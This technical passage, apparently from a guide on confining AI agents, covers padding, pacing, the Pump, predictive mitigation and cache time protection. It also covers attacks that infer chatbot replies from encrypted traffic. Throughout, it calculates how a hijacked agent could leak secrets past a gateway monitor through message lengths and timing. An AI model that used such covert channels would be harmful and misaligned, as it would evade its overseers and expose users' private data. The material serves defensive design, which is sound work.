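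Only padding all messages to the single fixed size closes the channel. This doubles the traffic here, but the increase depends heavily on how long the agent's messages normally are. If most are about 200 bytes, padding every message to 4,096 bytes multiplies the traffic by roughly 20.

Padding to powers of two works better against a side channel than against a covert one. The table shows the most a hijacked agent can leak, which it does by using every size equally often. By that measure, powers of two save only 0.3 bits compared with 256-byte blocks, and they have five times the overhead. An honest agent whose lengths are evenly spread would send half its messages at 4,096 bytes, a quarter at 2,048, and so on. An eavesdropper would then learn about two bits per message on average, compared with four for 256-byte blocks.

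Padmé, a scheme from *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (2018), takes a middle course for data whose size varies widely. It rounds a length up to a limited number of significant binary digits, much as one might round 1,137 up to 1,200. For a message of L = 1,100 bytes it works like this:

1. Find E = ⌊log₂ L⌋, the exponent of the largest power of two that isn't above L. Here E = 10, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.
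2. Find S = ⌊log₂ E⌋ + 1, the number of binary digits needed to write E. Here S = 4.
3. Round L up until its last E − S binary digits are zero. Here that means the next multiple of 2⁶ = 64, which is 1,152.

Padmé pads a 1,100-byte message to 1,152 bytes, an increase of 4.7%. Rounding up to a multiple of 256 would give 1,280 bytes, and rounding up to a power of two would give 2,048. Padmé's largest percentage increase is 11.1%, which occurs when it pads a 9-byte message to 10 bytes.

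Padmé leaks more than padding to 256-byte blocks does for messages up to 4,096 bytes, but it has the advantage with larger files. If files can be up to 2³⁰ bytes, about a gigabyte, padding to 256-byte blocks leaves about 4.2 million possible sizes, so a file's padded size can reveal up to 22 bits. Padding to powers of two leaves only 31 sizes, or 5 bits, but can almost double a file. Padmé leaves 620 sizes, or 9.3 bits, and adds at most about 3% to any file over 64 kilobytes.

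### Random filler and random length

"Random padding" can mean that the gateway fills a message up to a fixed size with random bytes, or that it adds a random number of bytes. These two methods have very different effects.

Random content is a sensible choice of filler because it looks like encrypted data, so it doesn't reveal where the real message ends to someone who sees the raw bytes. A long run of zeros would shrink if other software later compressed the message, and the true length would show again. The gateway should generate the filler itself, because a hijacked agent could write the secret into any filler it supplied.

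Padding by a random amount gives much weaker protection. Suppose the gateway adds between 0 and 255 bytes, each amount equally likely, and the assistant sends one of two standard replies every day. The reply is 1,000 bytes long if a merger is going ahead and 1,020 if it isn't. The padding has a standard deviation of about 74 bytes, so a single message usually reveals little. If the observer averages 400 messages, the uncertainty in the average falls to 74 / √400, or less than 4 bytes, and the 20-byte difference is easy to see. An observer who knows the padding rule can do better by looking for totals below 1,020 bytes, which only the shorter reply can produce. About 8% of the shorter replies have such a total, so the chance of seeing none in 100 of them is 0.03%.

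With 256-byte blocks, both replies are padded to 1,024 bytes every time, so an observer learns no more from a million repetitions than from one. *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs*, which introduces the Padmé padding scheme, rejects random lengths partly because adversaries can typically cancel them out statistically over many observations. The protection depends on where the block boundary falls. If the replies were 1,020 and 1,030 bytes long, they would be padded to 1,024 and 1,280 bytes, and an observer could tell them apart on the first day.

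Random padding doesn't stop a hijacked agent either. The agent can use only lengths that are 256 bytes apart, such as 1, 257 and 513, so that the padded sizes never overlap. This gives it 16 distinct signals, or four bits per message. Padding to blocks of 256 bytes allows the same maximum and adds the same average filler, 127.5 bytes, so random padding is weaker over repeated messages without adding any less filler.

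### Long outputs in several blocks

Some outputs won't fit into the largest size class. If the gateway cuts them into blocks of 4,096 bytes, all the blocks look alike, but an observer can count them. An output of up to 65,536 bytes takes between 1 and 16 blocks, so the count can carry four bits.

The gateway can close this channel by always sending 16 blocks, with dummy blocks after the real ones. Allowing only 1, 4 or 16 blocks requires less padding and limits the information carried by the count to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. In both cases the gateway must control how the output is split. If the agent controls it, it can send a text as three separate emails, each padded to one of 13 sizes, and the sizes together can carry 3 × 3.7 = 11.1 bits. Blocks sent as soon as they are ready also leak information through their timing, and preventing this requires a release schedule.

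### Token lengths in streamed replies

Chatbots split their output into much smaller pieces than this. A language model generates a reply one token at a time, and most services send each token, or a small group, as soon as it is generated so the user can start reading. Encryption hides the tokens, but an eavesdropper can still see a long series of packet sizes.

Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues (2024), in *What Was Your Prompt?*, showed how much such a series can reveal. Some services sent each new token alone, so an eavesdropper could get the token lengths directly from the message sizes. Others sent the whole reply so far, so the eavesdropper had to subtract each size from the next. Many sentences can fit the same list of lengths. A sentence with one unknown four-letter noun and one unknown five-letter noun has at least 880 × 905, or about 796,000, grammatical solutions. The researchers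 therefore trained a language model on sample replies from the assistant under attack to turn lengths into sentences. A second model reconstructed the later sentences, using the earlier guesses as context.

They report accurately reconstructing 29% of replies and identifying the correct topic for 55%. The 55% figure is for the opening part of each reply and uses a loose test, a similarity score above 0.5. For example, a guess that alcohol harms sleep patterns passed when the real sentence was about liver function. For whole replies, 38% passed this test.

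Grouping tokens made the attack less successful. It worked on 17.7% of opening segments when OpenAI's API sent tokens in pairs, compared with 38.2% for ungrouped replies in the browser. Weiss and colleagues advised providers to add random padding, send tokens in larger groups or send each reply all at once. The last option hides the individual token lengths but not the total length. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for other companies, soon added text of random length to each streamed token.

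### Whisper Leak and the providers' fixes

McDonald and Bar Or tried to recognise only the topic of a conversation, which is possible even when a provider groups its tokens. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and put each one to 28 models about 100 times. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. For each reply they recorded the sizes and arrival times of the encrypted data, then trained three kinds of classifier to pick out the money-laundering questions. They held back 20 of the 100 versions for testing, so the classifiers had to recognise new wordings.

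The score, the area under the precision–recall curve, is 100% if a classifier ranks every target conversation above all the others. The best classifier for each model scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest score was 71.2%, on Amazon's Nova Lite. Classifiers could usually identify the target conversations from sizes alone.

The paper also projects that if only one conversation in 10,000 concerned the topic, then for 17 models, an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. The data can't support that claim. Even if a classifier made no mistakes on the 11,716 unrelated questions, its true error rate could be as high as 1 in 3,900 (at 95% confidence). At that rate, an eavesdropper who found 20% of the targets would get about 13 false alarms for each one found. McDonald and Bar Or warn that these projections are extrapolations, and add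 that an attacker might do better with more training data or with conversations of several turns, which they didn't test.

They then tested three defences on GPT-4o mini, which they chose because it was both highly vulnerable and hard to protect.

| Defence | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Text of random length added to each streamed token | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Five tokens in each packet (simulated) | 98.2% | 94.8% |
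| Dummy packets at random intervals (simulated) | 98.1% | 93.3% |

The drop within each row is more informative than the scores themselves. In the main test, the same kind of classifier scored 91.3% on the Microsoft-hosted GPT-4o mini without padding, lower than the padded score in the first row. The difference between the two datasets evidently affected the score more than padding did.

Grouping tokens worked better on most of the other models in the simulation, where groups of five removed most of the risk. It seemed less effective on real services. The attack scored 99% on Alibaba's Qwen models, which already sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, and 91.2% on Claude 3 Haiku, which sent about six. Dummy packets lowered the size-based attack's score from 90.0% to 72.1% for one Grok model but didn't lower it for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

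The researchers notified the providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI had fixes in place by August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft chose padding of random length. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably makes the attack impractical for now, and suggest that the remaining leak comes from timing and cumulative sizes.

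Random padding still leaks a reply's cumulative size because the random amounts average out over the packets in a single reply. If a service adds between 0 and 31 bytes to each of 400 packets, the total padding will be about 6,200 bytes, give or take 185. An eavesdropper can subtract 6,200 from the observed total to get a fair estimate of the reply's length. The padding also doesn't hide the number of packets.

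*NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recovered much more than the topic. It examined seven common ways of deploying chatbots and found full defences in only one. Padding was rare because it requires changes to the streaming software, which most companies that build on someone else's model can't make. The attacker uses the same application to build a collection of conversations and their traffic patterns. Language models then use the closest matches to the user's traffic to guess both the question and the reply. On medical and legal conversations, this recovered about 70% of the information on average. Conversations within such a narrow field resemble one another, which may account for part of the score.

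The models in these studies are old, but newer models don't remove the leak because it comes from streaming and encryption. An agent that sends email can avoid the streaming form of the leak because the recipient doesn't need to see the text as it is generated. The gateway can wait for the complete email and pad it once.

### Recognising agents and websites by their traffic

The user's own connection to an agent remains exposed. An agent that calls tools produces a more distinctive traffic pattern than a chatbot. When it generates an image, for example, the traffic consists of a short description, a pause, and then a large burst of data.

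In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) built a classifier called AgentPrint that uses these patterns. It divides encrypted traffic into short time slices and records the number of packets and the amount of data in each. AgentPrint distinguished five kinds of agent behaviour with 94.1% accuracy and identified the right agent out of 50 with 86.7% accuracy. It was less accurate, though still effective, when the traffic included agents that were not in its training data.

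The choice of agents can also hint at the user's occupation, since programmers and doctors tend to use different ones. The researchers simulated 3,306 users in occupations where language models are especially useful, and sorted the occupations into 12 groups. The correct group was among AgentPrint's top three guesses for 73.9% of these users. The figure was 58.9% for simulated users from all occupations and 69.1% for 49 real people, judged by the agents they preferred. Three random guesses would include the correct group 25% of the time if the groups were equally common.

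Padding each packet to the same size would leave most of this pattern intact, because AgentPrint also counts packets. The same problem arose earlier in research on website fingerprinting, which identifies the site someone is visiting from encrypted traffic. Metere reports that Kevin Dyer and colleagues showed in 2012 that efficient countermeasures, including adaptive padding and small random delays, still leak, and that only sending at a truly constant rate defeats a determined analyst. A constant rate requires sending dummy data whenever the agent is idle, which adds the overhead that efficient countermeasures are meant to avoid.

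### Choosing size classes for an output

The gateway should have a separate set of size classes for each type of output, based on the lengths that the type normally has. For the mailbox assistant, they might look like this:

| Output | Usual length | Size classes | Most the length can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert or short answer | Up to 200 bytes | 256 bytes | 0 bits |
| Project summary | 600 to 1,800 bytes | 2,048 bytes | 0 bits |
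| Free-form email | Up to 16 KB | 2, 4, 8 or 16 KB | 2 bits |
| Attachment | 64 KB to 16 MB | Nine powers of two | 3.2 bits |

The last column applies only if the assistant can't choose the type. If it can, it has 14 sizes to choose from, and each message can carry up to 3.8 bits. An assistant that handles very sensitive data might therefore get one size for every text message and no permission to send attachments. Padmé would add much less filler to the attachments, but it allows 257 sizes in that range, so the length of each attachment could carry eight bits.

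Two outputs should be in the same size class, meaning they are padded to the same length, if telling them apart would reveal a secret. A hospital's letter about a normal test result might be 900 bytes long and a letter about an abnormal one 1,400. Rounding each up to a multiple of 256 gives 1,024 and 1,536 bytes, so an eavesdropper can still infer the result from the length. Padding both to 2,048 bytes hides the result. The operator should fix the size classes in advance, because classes that adapt to recent traffic can reveal what that traffic contained.

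The operator also needs a rule for outputs that are too long for the padded size. Splitting them reveals the number of pieces, and rejecting them can reveal to an observer that something unusual happened. For summaries, it is usually best to have the assistant shorten the text before the gateway releases anything.

Several symptoms point to badly chosen classes:

- **Mostly filler.** If 95% of messages use less than a quarter of their class, a smaller class would save a lot of traffic. Adding one creates a second visible size, however, so each message can then carry up to one bit.
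- **Frequent overflow.** If many summaries need a second block, the largest class is too small and the number of blocks has become a signal.
- **A class with only one kind of content.** If only rejection letters ever reach 4,096 bytes, the size identifies them as surely as a subject line would.
- **Crowding at a boundary.** A cluster of messages just above and just below a boundary means that small differences in wording change the visible size. A hijacked agent can produce the same pattern on purpose, by adding or dropping a few words.

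## Pacing outputs to hide their timing

A hijacked assistant can send information by choosing when a summary leaves the gateway, even if the summary's wording and length are standard. Suppose an accomplice expects one summary each hour and notes its arrival time to the nearest second. The 3,600 possible times can carry log₂ 3,600, or about 11.8 bits. Noting the time to the nearest millisecond raises this to 21.8 bits. In principle, the amount of information has no limit, as Zhang, Askarov and Myers point out in *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems*.

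Pacing means releasing outputs on a schedule that doesn't depend on when the agent produced them. Its main drawback is that finished messages have to wait.

### The capacity of a simple timing channel

Suppose a sender leaves a gap of either 1 or 2 seconds before each message, and the receiver can always tell which. If both gaps are equally common, each one carries one bit and lasts 1.5 seconds on average, so the rate is 0.67 bits per second. The sender can raise this rate slightly by using the short gap more often.

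To find the maximum, let N(t) be the number of different sequences of gaps that last exactly t seconds. The last gap took either 1 or 2 seconds, so

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

With N(1) = 1 and N(2) = 2, this gives 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, the Fibonacci numbers. There are 89 sequences that last ten seconds, enough for 6.5 bits. As t grows, each number approaches φ ≈ 1.618 times the one before, where φ is the golden ratio. Each extra second therefore multiplies the number of possible messages by φ, and the capacity is

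C = log₂ φ ≈ 0.69 bits per second

At that rate a 256-bit key leaks in just over six minutes.

*A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) derives the same result for delays of τ and 2τ, where the capacity is (log₂ φ)/τ. If the sender can also use 3τ, 4τ and so on, the capacity rises towards 1/τ, or 1 bit per second in this example, because each second either contains a message or doesn't.

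For any list of distinguishable gaps t₁, t₂ and so on, the capacity C is the solution of

2^(−C·t₁) + 2^(−C·t₂) + … = 1

With gaps of 1 and 2 seconds, this gives log₂ φ again.

### Five defences, from weakest to strongest

The table compares five ways to control timing, each set to one minute, when all messages have the same content and size. Under this assumption, only the timing and number of messages can carry information.

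| Defence | What the observer still sees | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit: at least a minute between messages | The exact time of each message | 4.4 bits a minute if the observer reads times to the second, more with a finer clock |
| Random delay of up to a minute | Roughly when the agent produced each message | At least 1 bit a minute |
| Rounding up to the next full minute | Which minutes have messages, and how many | log₂(k + 1) bits a minute, for up to k messages at once |
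| Fixed windows with one release each | Which windows the agent used | 1 bit a minute |
| Constant rate with cover traffic | One message every minute | 0 bits |

A **rate limit** reduces the number of messages but still lets the agent choose when to send each one. It can wait 60 seconds, 61, 62 or longer, and for those gaps the formula gives a capacity of 4.4 bits a minute. At that rate, the agent can leak a 256-bit key in about an hour, with messages 79 seconds apart on average. If the observer reads times to a tenth of a second, the capacity rises to about 7 bits a minute.

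**Random delay** obscures when messages were produced, but a hijacked agent can still signal by spacing its messages far enough apart. If the delay is never more than a minute, a message produced at the start of a minute always leaves within that minute. An accomplice can therefore tell without error whether the agent produced one, and receives one bit a minute. The average delay is 30 seconds, the same as with one-minute windows, but windows limit the agent to one bit a minute, while random delay lets it send at least that much.

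Like random padding, random delay averages out over repeated messages. If the assistant takes 20 seconds to answer questions about one client and 26 seconds for another, a random delay of up to a minute hides the difference in any single reply, but not in the average of 100 replies.

**Rounding** holds each message until the next point on a time grid, such as the next full minute. This hides the exact time, but several messages may leave together, and an observer can count them. If up to seven can leave at once, the eight possible counts can carry three bits a minute. **Fixed windows** prevent this counting by releasing at most one message, or one batch of a standard size, in each window. **Cover traffic** fills unused windows with dummy messages, so that silence and activity look alike.

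### One-minute windows

With one-minute windows and a single message size, the agent can use a window or leave it empty. It can therefore leak at most one bit a minute, so leaking a 256-bit key takes at least 256 minutes, or about 4.3 hours. If the gateway allows four size classes, each window has five possible outcomes, because the agent can send a message in any of the four sizes or send nothing.

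| What an observer can see each minute | Possible outcomes | Most it can carry | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence or a message of one size | 2 | 1 bit | 4.3 hours |
| Silence or a message of four possible sizes | 5 | 2.3 bits | 110 minutes |
| Always a message, of four possible sizes | 4 | 2 bits | 128 minutes |
| Always a message, of one size | 1 | 0 bits | No time is enough |

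In the third row, cover traffic means the agent can no longer signal by staying silent, but it still chooses the size of its messages, so the capacity falls only from 2.3 bits to 2. Cover traffic therefore achieves little unless the gateway also pads every message to the same size.

Windows limit the leak only if the agent can't influence them. The gateway has to fix their start times in advance, because a window that opens when the agent makes its first request reveals the time of that request. If several messages are waiting, the gateway must also order them by a fixed rule.

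The final wait should come after all other processing. If the gateway starts filtering and padding a message when the window opens, a message that takes longer to process will leave later, and the difference may be measurable. In Zhao and colleagues' AgenticOS, the Logic Shutter batches requests into windows before the gateway filters and pads them. The gateway also has its own pacing control, which would have to run last to remove this variation.

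### When cover traffic works

Dummy messages protect against an observer who can't tell them from real ones, such as an eavesdropper who sees only encrypted messages of equal size. They usually don't protect against the recipient, who can open a dummy and see that it is one. An accomplice who reads the manager's inbox would still learn which windows the assistant used.

To hide timing from a recipient, the gateway has to send a message that is equally genuine whether or not the agent acted. It could fetch the same public page every minute and let the agent read the latest copy at any time. The page's owner sees identical requests and can't tell which copies the agent used. For reports to people, trusted software could send the current project status every morning from a database that the agent can't change. This approach is another use of Lampson's masking, and it works only when the agent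 doesn't need to decide anything about the message.

Metere's monitor can send dummy messages at a constant rate or at random times (a Poisson process). Dummies added at random times don't hide the increase in total traffic when the agent is busy, so an observer who counts messages for long enough can still detect activity. To close the channel, the gateway has to send exactly one message in each window and use a dummy only when no real message is waiting.

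The extra traffic is small for text. One 2,048-byte message every minute is about 2.9 megabytes a day. If the assistant has only ten real messages to send that day, the other 1,430 are dummies. Another computer can discard them automatically, but nobody would accept them in an inbox.

### The Enclawed timing test

Metere tested two of these defences in Enclawed, the agent system described earlier. A simulated attacker hid random bits in the gaps between messages, and a receiver tried to recover them after the monitor had adjusted the timing. Rounding the send times left roughly a fifth of the channel open. Paced release, which sends messages at a steady rate, reduced the measured leak to zero, and the receiver did no better than chance. The published results include no separate figure for the monitor's random delays.

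A timing signal can survive rounding. Suppose the grid points are ten seconds apart and the attacker sends two messages either 2 or 8 seconds apart, with the first at a random time between grid points. The messages end up at different grid points 20% of the time with the short gap and 80% of the time with the long one. A receiver who guesses "long" when the grid points differ and "short" when they match is right 80% of the time and gets about 0.28 bits per gap.

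This attacker is less capable than the one in Metere's threat model, who knows how the defence works. An attacker who knows the grid can use gaps of exactly 10 or 20 seconds, which rounding leaves unchanged. Such gaps can carry up to 0.069 bits per second, or about 4.2 bits a minute. The one-fifth figure therefore describes one way of encoding data and is not a limit on what rounding lets through.

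The zero for paced release also depends on how fast the attacker sends messages. Metere describes consecutive messages as "at least one cadence apart", where the cadence is the chosen interval, and says the defence works against an attacker who sends fast enough to encode bits. If messages arrive faster than the monitor releases them, a queue forms and every gap is one cadence long. A slow sender doesn't create a queue. If the cadence is one minute, the sender can leave 60, 75 or 90 seconds between messages, and a monitor that enforces only a minimum gap would release each message immediately. Such a monitor is equivalent to the rate limit in the first row of the table of defences, which has a capacity of about 4.4 bits a minute.

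Elsewhere Metere describes releases as pinned to a fixed cadence, which suggests fixed windows. If so, a slow sender could still leave windows empty and leak up to one bit per window. Both conclusions are inferences from the paper's wording, since Metere reports no test with a slow sender. Without cover traffic, paced release therefore seems to close the channel only while the agent always has a message waiting.

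Metere concedes that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send. With one-minute windows and no cover traffic, one bit per window adds up to 1,440 bits a day. Enclawed leaves cover traffic off by default because Metere considers it intrusive.

### The Pump

Long before AI agents, engineers had to pace acknowledgements between computer systems. According to Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck in *The Pump*, the US Naval Research Laboratory designed and built a device called the Pump to pass messages from a less secret system, Low, to a more secret one, High. Low needs an acknowledgement of each message to determine whether to resend it. But if High controls when the acknowledgements arrive, a malicious program in High can use their timing to leak secrets to Low.

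In the 1993 design, the Pump stands between the two systems and works like this:

1. Low sends a message. The Pump puts it in a buffer, which is a queue with a fixed number of places, and acknowledges it.
2. High takes messages from the buffer at its own speed and acknowledges them to the Pump.
3. If the buffer is full, Low's next acknowledgement has to wait until High removes a message.

High can affect Low's acknowledgements directly only in the third step. If Low is the slowest of the three, the buffer never fills. If the Pump is the slowest, the buffer can fill, but High always responds sooner than the Pump acknowledges Low, so the acknowledgements don't reflect High's speed. The channel therefore exists only when High is the slowest. But a malicious High can work slowly until the buffer is full, then control how long each acknowledgement takes. Without further protection, the capacity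 can approach 1/O bits per second, where O is the shortest time in which the Pump can return an acknowledgement. If O is 10 milliseconds, the capacity can approach 100 bits per second.

Kang and Moskowitz therefore have the Pump add a random delay to each acknowledgement it sends to Low, aiming to match High's average response time over the last m messages. Faster acknowledgements would lead Low to send messages faster than High could remove them, filling the buffer, while slower ones would leave High idle. With matched averages, an honest system loses almost no performance, but if High slows down to send a signal, it also slows its later signals.

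The delays follow an exponential distribution, so longer delays are less likely but there is no maximum. Kang and Moskowitz reject delays spread evenly over a fixed range because High could signal with a delay longer than the range allows, and Low would recognise it with certainty. They accept that a practical system needs a cut-off, but it can be very long.

With a buffer of n places, and m at least n, they put the worst-case capacity at 1/(n × O). A buffer of 100 places would reduce the 100 bits per second in the example to 1, but a 256-bit key could still leak in a little over four minutes. For more protection, they suggest increasing the delay as the buffer fills, for instance to twice High's average time at 80% full and three times at 90%.

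Their bound is less firm than "worst case" implies. They derive it from three strategies for a malicious High, but for the third they say only that they "feel" the bound still holds. They also appear to count each signal as one bit, although a signal chosen from more than two delays can carry more than that. *Characterizing the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump* nonetheless describes the design as a standard for mitigating this kind of channel.

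The Pump is a useful model for acknowledging messages sent to an AI agent. When a customer writes to an agent that handles private data, the gateway can send an acknowledgement as soon as it has stored the message. As long as the queue has room, the timing of the acknowledgement reveals nothing about when the agent read the message or how long it worked on it. The Pump doesn't cover the agent's reply, because it sends only acknowledgements from High to Low, never messages written by High.

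### Predictive mitigation

Fixed windows require the operator to choose an interval in advance. If it is too short, honest work often misses a window, and if it is too long, every message waits unnecessarily. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) proposes a program that wraps around the source of the outputs and bounds how much information their timing can carry. The program predicts when each output will be ready and holds any early output until the predicted time.

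A simple version might start with a schedule of one output per second:

1. If an output is ready early, it waits for its place in the schedule.
2. If no output is ready on time, the prediction has failed, and an observer can see this.
3. As a penalty, the program switches to a slower schedule, for example with twice the interval. The period under each schedule is called an epoch.

During an epoch the schedule determines all the release times, so an observer can learn only how many outputs occur before the schedule fails. To limit the total leak, the program has to limit the number of failures, or misses, and doubling the interval does this. The first miss takes at least 1 second, the second at least 2 more, the third at least 4 more, and so on. Reaching k misses therefore takes at least 2ᵏ − 1 seconds, so T seconds can contain at most log₂(T + 1) misses. Each possible miss either happens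 at one of T moments or doesn't happen, which carries at most log₂(T + 1) bits. The total is therefore at most

[log₂(T + 1)]² bits

At most 16 misses fit in a day, at 16.4 bits each, for a total of 262 bits. At most 24 fit in a year, at 24.9 bits each, for a total of 598 bits. Fewer release times are available after each miss, and taking this into account lowers the first day's limit to about 143 bits. One-minute windows without cover traffic allow up to 1,440 bits in a day and 525,600 in a year.

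The same penalty makes the simple version unsuitable for an agent that is often idle. If the mailbox assistant has nothing to send for eight hours overnight, it misses 14 scheduled releases, and by morning the interval is 2¹⁴ seconds, about four and a half hours. Cover traffic would prevent these misses, but then an ordinary fixed schedule would also work.

*Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems* (Zhang, Askarov and Myers, 2011) extends the method to systems that answer requests from several clients. Its main idea is that predictions can use any public information. If the time of a request is public, for example, the gateway can schedule the answer for 30 seconds later, and a night without requests no longer counts as a series of missed predictions. This suits an agent that answers outside requests, but it doesn't help with messages the agent decides to send on its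 own, because the gateway has no public event from which to predict them.

A low total can also hide a serious leak about one person. If 99 clients' files each take less than 30 seconds to process and one client's file takes five minutes, only that file causes a miss. Anyone who knows which file is slow can identify the client from a single delayed answer. The operator could prevent this by making the first interval longer than the slowest file takes, but everyone else would then have to wait.

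Askarov and colleagues say that mitigators of this kind can keep leakage within any chosen limit, but that doing so reduces performance. The operator can set that limit before the system runs, whereas Metere's figures show only what particular attacks achieved in a test.

### What pacing costs

A message that finishes at a random time waits half a window on average. With no cover traffic and one message size, the trade-off looks like this:

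| Window | Average wait | Most it can carry in a day | Time to leak a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 17,280 bits | 21 minutes |
| 1 minute | 30 seconds | 1,440 bits | 4.3 hours |
| 15 minutes | 7.5 minutes | 96 bits | 2.7 days |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 1 bit | 256 days |

Halving the leak rate doubles the wait. Bursts also take longer, because a gateway that releases one message per window needs ten windows to send ten messages that are ready together.

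Agents that call outside tools can lose much more time, since each call often depends on the answer to the last one. Suppose a task needs 20 calls, and each takes six seconds, including the model's time to decide on the next step. Without pacing, the task takes two minutes. With one-minute windows, each call must wait for a new window, so the task takes 20 minutes. With five-second windows, each six-second step takes up two windows, so the task takes 3 minutes and 20 seconds.

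Longer windows reduce the total leak from such a task by less than they reduce the leak rate. The five-second windows allow 12 bits a minute, or 40 bits over the whole task. The one-minute windows allow only one bit a minute, but the task lasts six times as long, so the total is 20 bits. These totals apply only if the gateway ends the session on schedule, because otherwise a hijacked agent can keep working and leak more.

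Long windows are often acceptable for background agents. If an assistant prepares a report overnight for someone who reads it at nine, a 15-minute delay doesn't matter. The same is true of routine backups, invoices due at the end of the week, and daily updates from one database to another. Cover traffic is also practical for these tasks when the recipient is a computer.

In a live conversation, a 30-second pause before each answer would annoy most users, so Metere leaves paced release off by default. But a chat service can pace a streamed reply at a much finer scale. Suppose the model generates 50 tokens a second and the gateway releases equal-sized packets at the equivalent of 40 tokens a second. A 400-token reply then takes about ten seconds instead of eight, and the short buffer hides small variations in the model's speed. If a longer pause empties the buffer, the gateway has to send filler.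 It also has to pad the total length of the reply, as described in the section on padding.

An agent that talks to its user and also contacts outsiders can send its outputs on two schedules, with short intervals for replies to the user and longer ones for everything else. The operator should choose both schedules before the session begins. If the gateway slows down only after the agent has opened a confidential file, an observer can tell from the change when the agent opened it.

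Urgent messages, such as security alerts, may need an exception to the pacing. If the agent can send at most one urgent message a day, at any full minute, it has 1,441 options, including sending nothing. Its choice can carry about 10.5 bits a day, so the gateway might require a person to approve each urgent message.

Whether a delay is worthwhile also depends on the secret. With 15-minute windows, at most 96 bits of a 256-bit key can leak before it expires if its owner replaces it every day. But a longer window only postpones the leak of a one-bit secret, such as whether a merger is going ahead, so the operator needs cover traffic that the observer can't recognise, or a message that goes out regardless of what the secret is.

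## Scheduling work on shared machines and models

The gateway can pace only the messages that pass through it, but two tasks on the same machine can also communicate by slowing each other down. Suppose the mailbox assistant shares a server with a second agent that reads only public web pages. Because the second agent holds no private data, its operator lets it post freely. If the mailbox assistant can signal the secret to it by slowing the machine, the second agent can publish that secret in an ordinary post. A label check would allow the post, because nothing the second agent has read carries a secret label. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents asked to communicate across separate virtual machines could do so through the hardware they shared.

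### How one task slows another

Tasks on one machine can affect each other through at least three shared resources:

- **Processor time.** The operating system gives each task a turn, or slot, of perhaps 10 milliseconds. If a task stops early, the next one starts early and can notice. Hu and Mason, in *Lattice scheduler method for reducing the impact of covert-channel countermeasures*, a patent from Digital Equipment Corporation, give the example of a sender that uses either all or half of its slot. If the receiver always uses its own full slot, each signal takes 17.5 milliseconds on average. That is about 57 bits a second, enough to leak a 256-bit key in 4.5 seconds.
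- **Caches.** A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. When one task fills it, another task's data gets pushed out. The second task then has to fetch that data from slower main memory, and the delay reveals which parts of the cache the first task used.
- **Storage and its connections.** Tasks share disks, and they share the bus, which connects processors to main memory. If one task floods the bus with requests, the others wait longer. Gray, in *On Introducing Noise into the Bus-Contention Channel*, describes a channel of this kind that could carry more than 1,000 bits a second.

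In each case the receiver compares the speed of its own work with some kind of clock. A defender can therefore remove the differences in speed or take away the clock.

### Fixed slots and lattice scheduling

Deterministic scheduling gives each task a preset slot and leaves the processor idle if the task finishes early, so the start of the next slot doesn't depend on how much time the last task used. Hu and Mason say this closes the processor-time channel but is likely to perform poorly. If tasks use 60% of their slots on average, the processor is idle 40% of the time.

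Their lattice scheduler uses labels to recover some of that time. It can give one task's unused time to another only if the second task may read everything the first may read. A public task's unused time can go to a task with confidential files, but not the other way round. A signal sent in the permitted direction doesn't matter, because the receiver could have read the data openly. If no eligible task is ready, the processor can idle.

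The same rule lets the system clear the cache less often. Suppose four groups of tasks have the labels public, internal, confidential and secret, each stricter than the last. If they run in that order, the system has to clear the cache only when it goes from secret back to public, once per cycle instead of four times.

This arrangement suits a single organisation with a hierarchy of labels. For a cloud provider whose customers may not read each other's data, the lattice scheduler performs no better than ordinary fixed slots, because no customer can pass unused time to another and every switch between customers requires clearing.

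### Why time slots leave the cache readable

Fixed time slots control when a task runs, but they don't clear the data it leaves in the cache. Even if every slot starts and ends on time, the task that runs after the mailbox assistant can measure how long its own data takes to load and learn which parts of the cache the assistant used.

Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, built a defence into seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs of isolation that leave out timing. When the processor switches from one isolated group of tasks to another, it works roughly like this:

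1. The kernel blocks interrupts that belong to the first group. An interrupt makes the processor stop what it is doing, so a task could otherwise signal by setting a timer to go off during someone else's slot.
2. It switches to a separate copy of itself, because the groups could otherwise signal through their use of the kernel's code.
3. It clears the small caches inside the processor core.
4. It loads the little data that the kernel copies still share, so that this data is in the same state whatever the first group did.
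5. It waits until a fixed time has passed since the end of the slot.

The wait is necessary because clearing takes longer when the first group has changed more data. In *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), the system's designer sets the padding time for each group, which should be at least as long as the slowest possible clear.

Clearing doesn't work for a cache that several cores use at once, and takes too long for a large one. The kernel divides these caches instead. Each page of memory can occupy only one region of the cache, called its colour, and the kernel gives each group pages of different colours. The number of colours is

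cache size / (number of ways × page size)

where the number of ways is how many places the cache has for any one piece of data. A 256-kilobyte cache with eight ways and 4-kilobyte pages has 256 / (8 × 4) = 8 colours, so it can serve at most eight isolated groups. A 32-kilobyte cache with eight ways has only one colour, which is why the kernel has to clear it.

Ge and colleagues measured how many bits a receiver could learn from each signal, on an Intel processor and an Arm processor:

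| What the sender used | Without protection | With time protection |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest data cache (Intel) | 4.0 bits | 0.0006 bits |
| Second-level cache (Intel) | 2.7 bits | 0.05 bits |
| Cache of memory addresses (Intel) | 2.3 bits | 0.017 bits, within noise |
| Shared kernel, with the tasks' own memory already divided (Intel) | 0.79 bits | 0.0006 bits |
| Time taken to clear the caches (Arm) | 1.4 bits | 0.21 bits, within noise |

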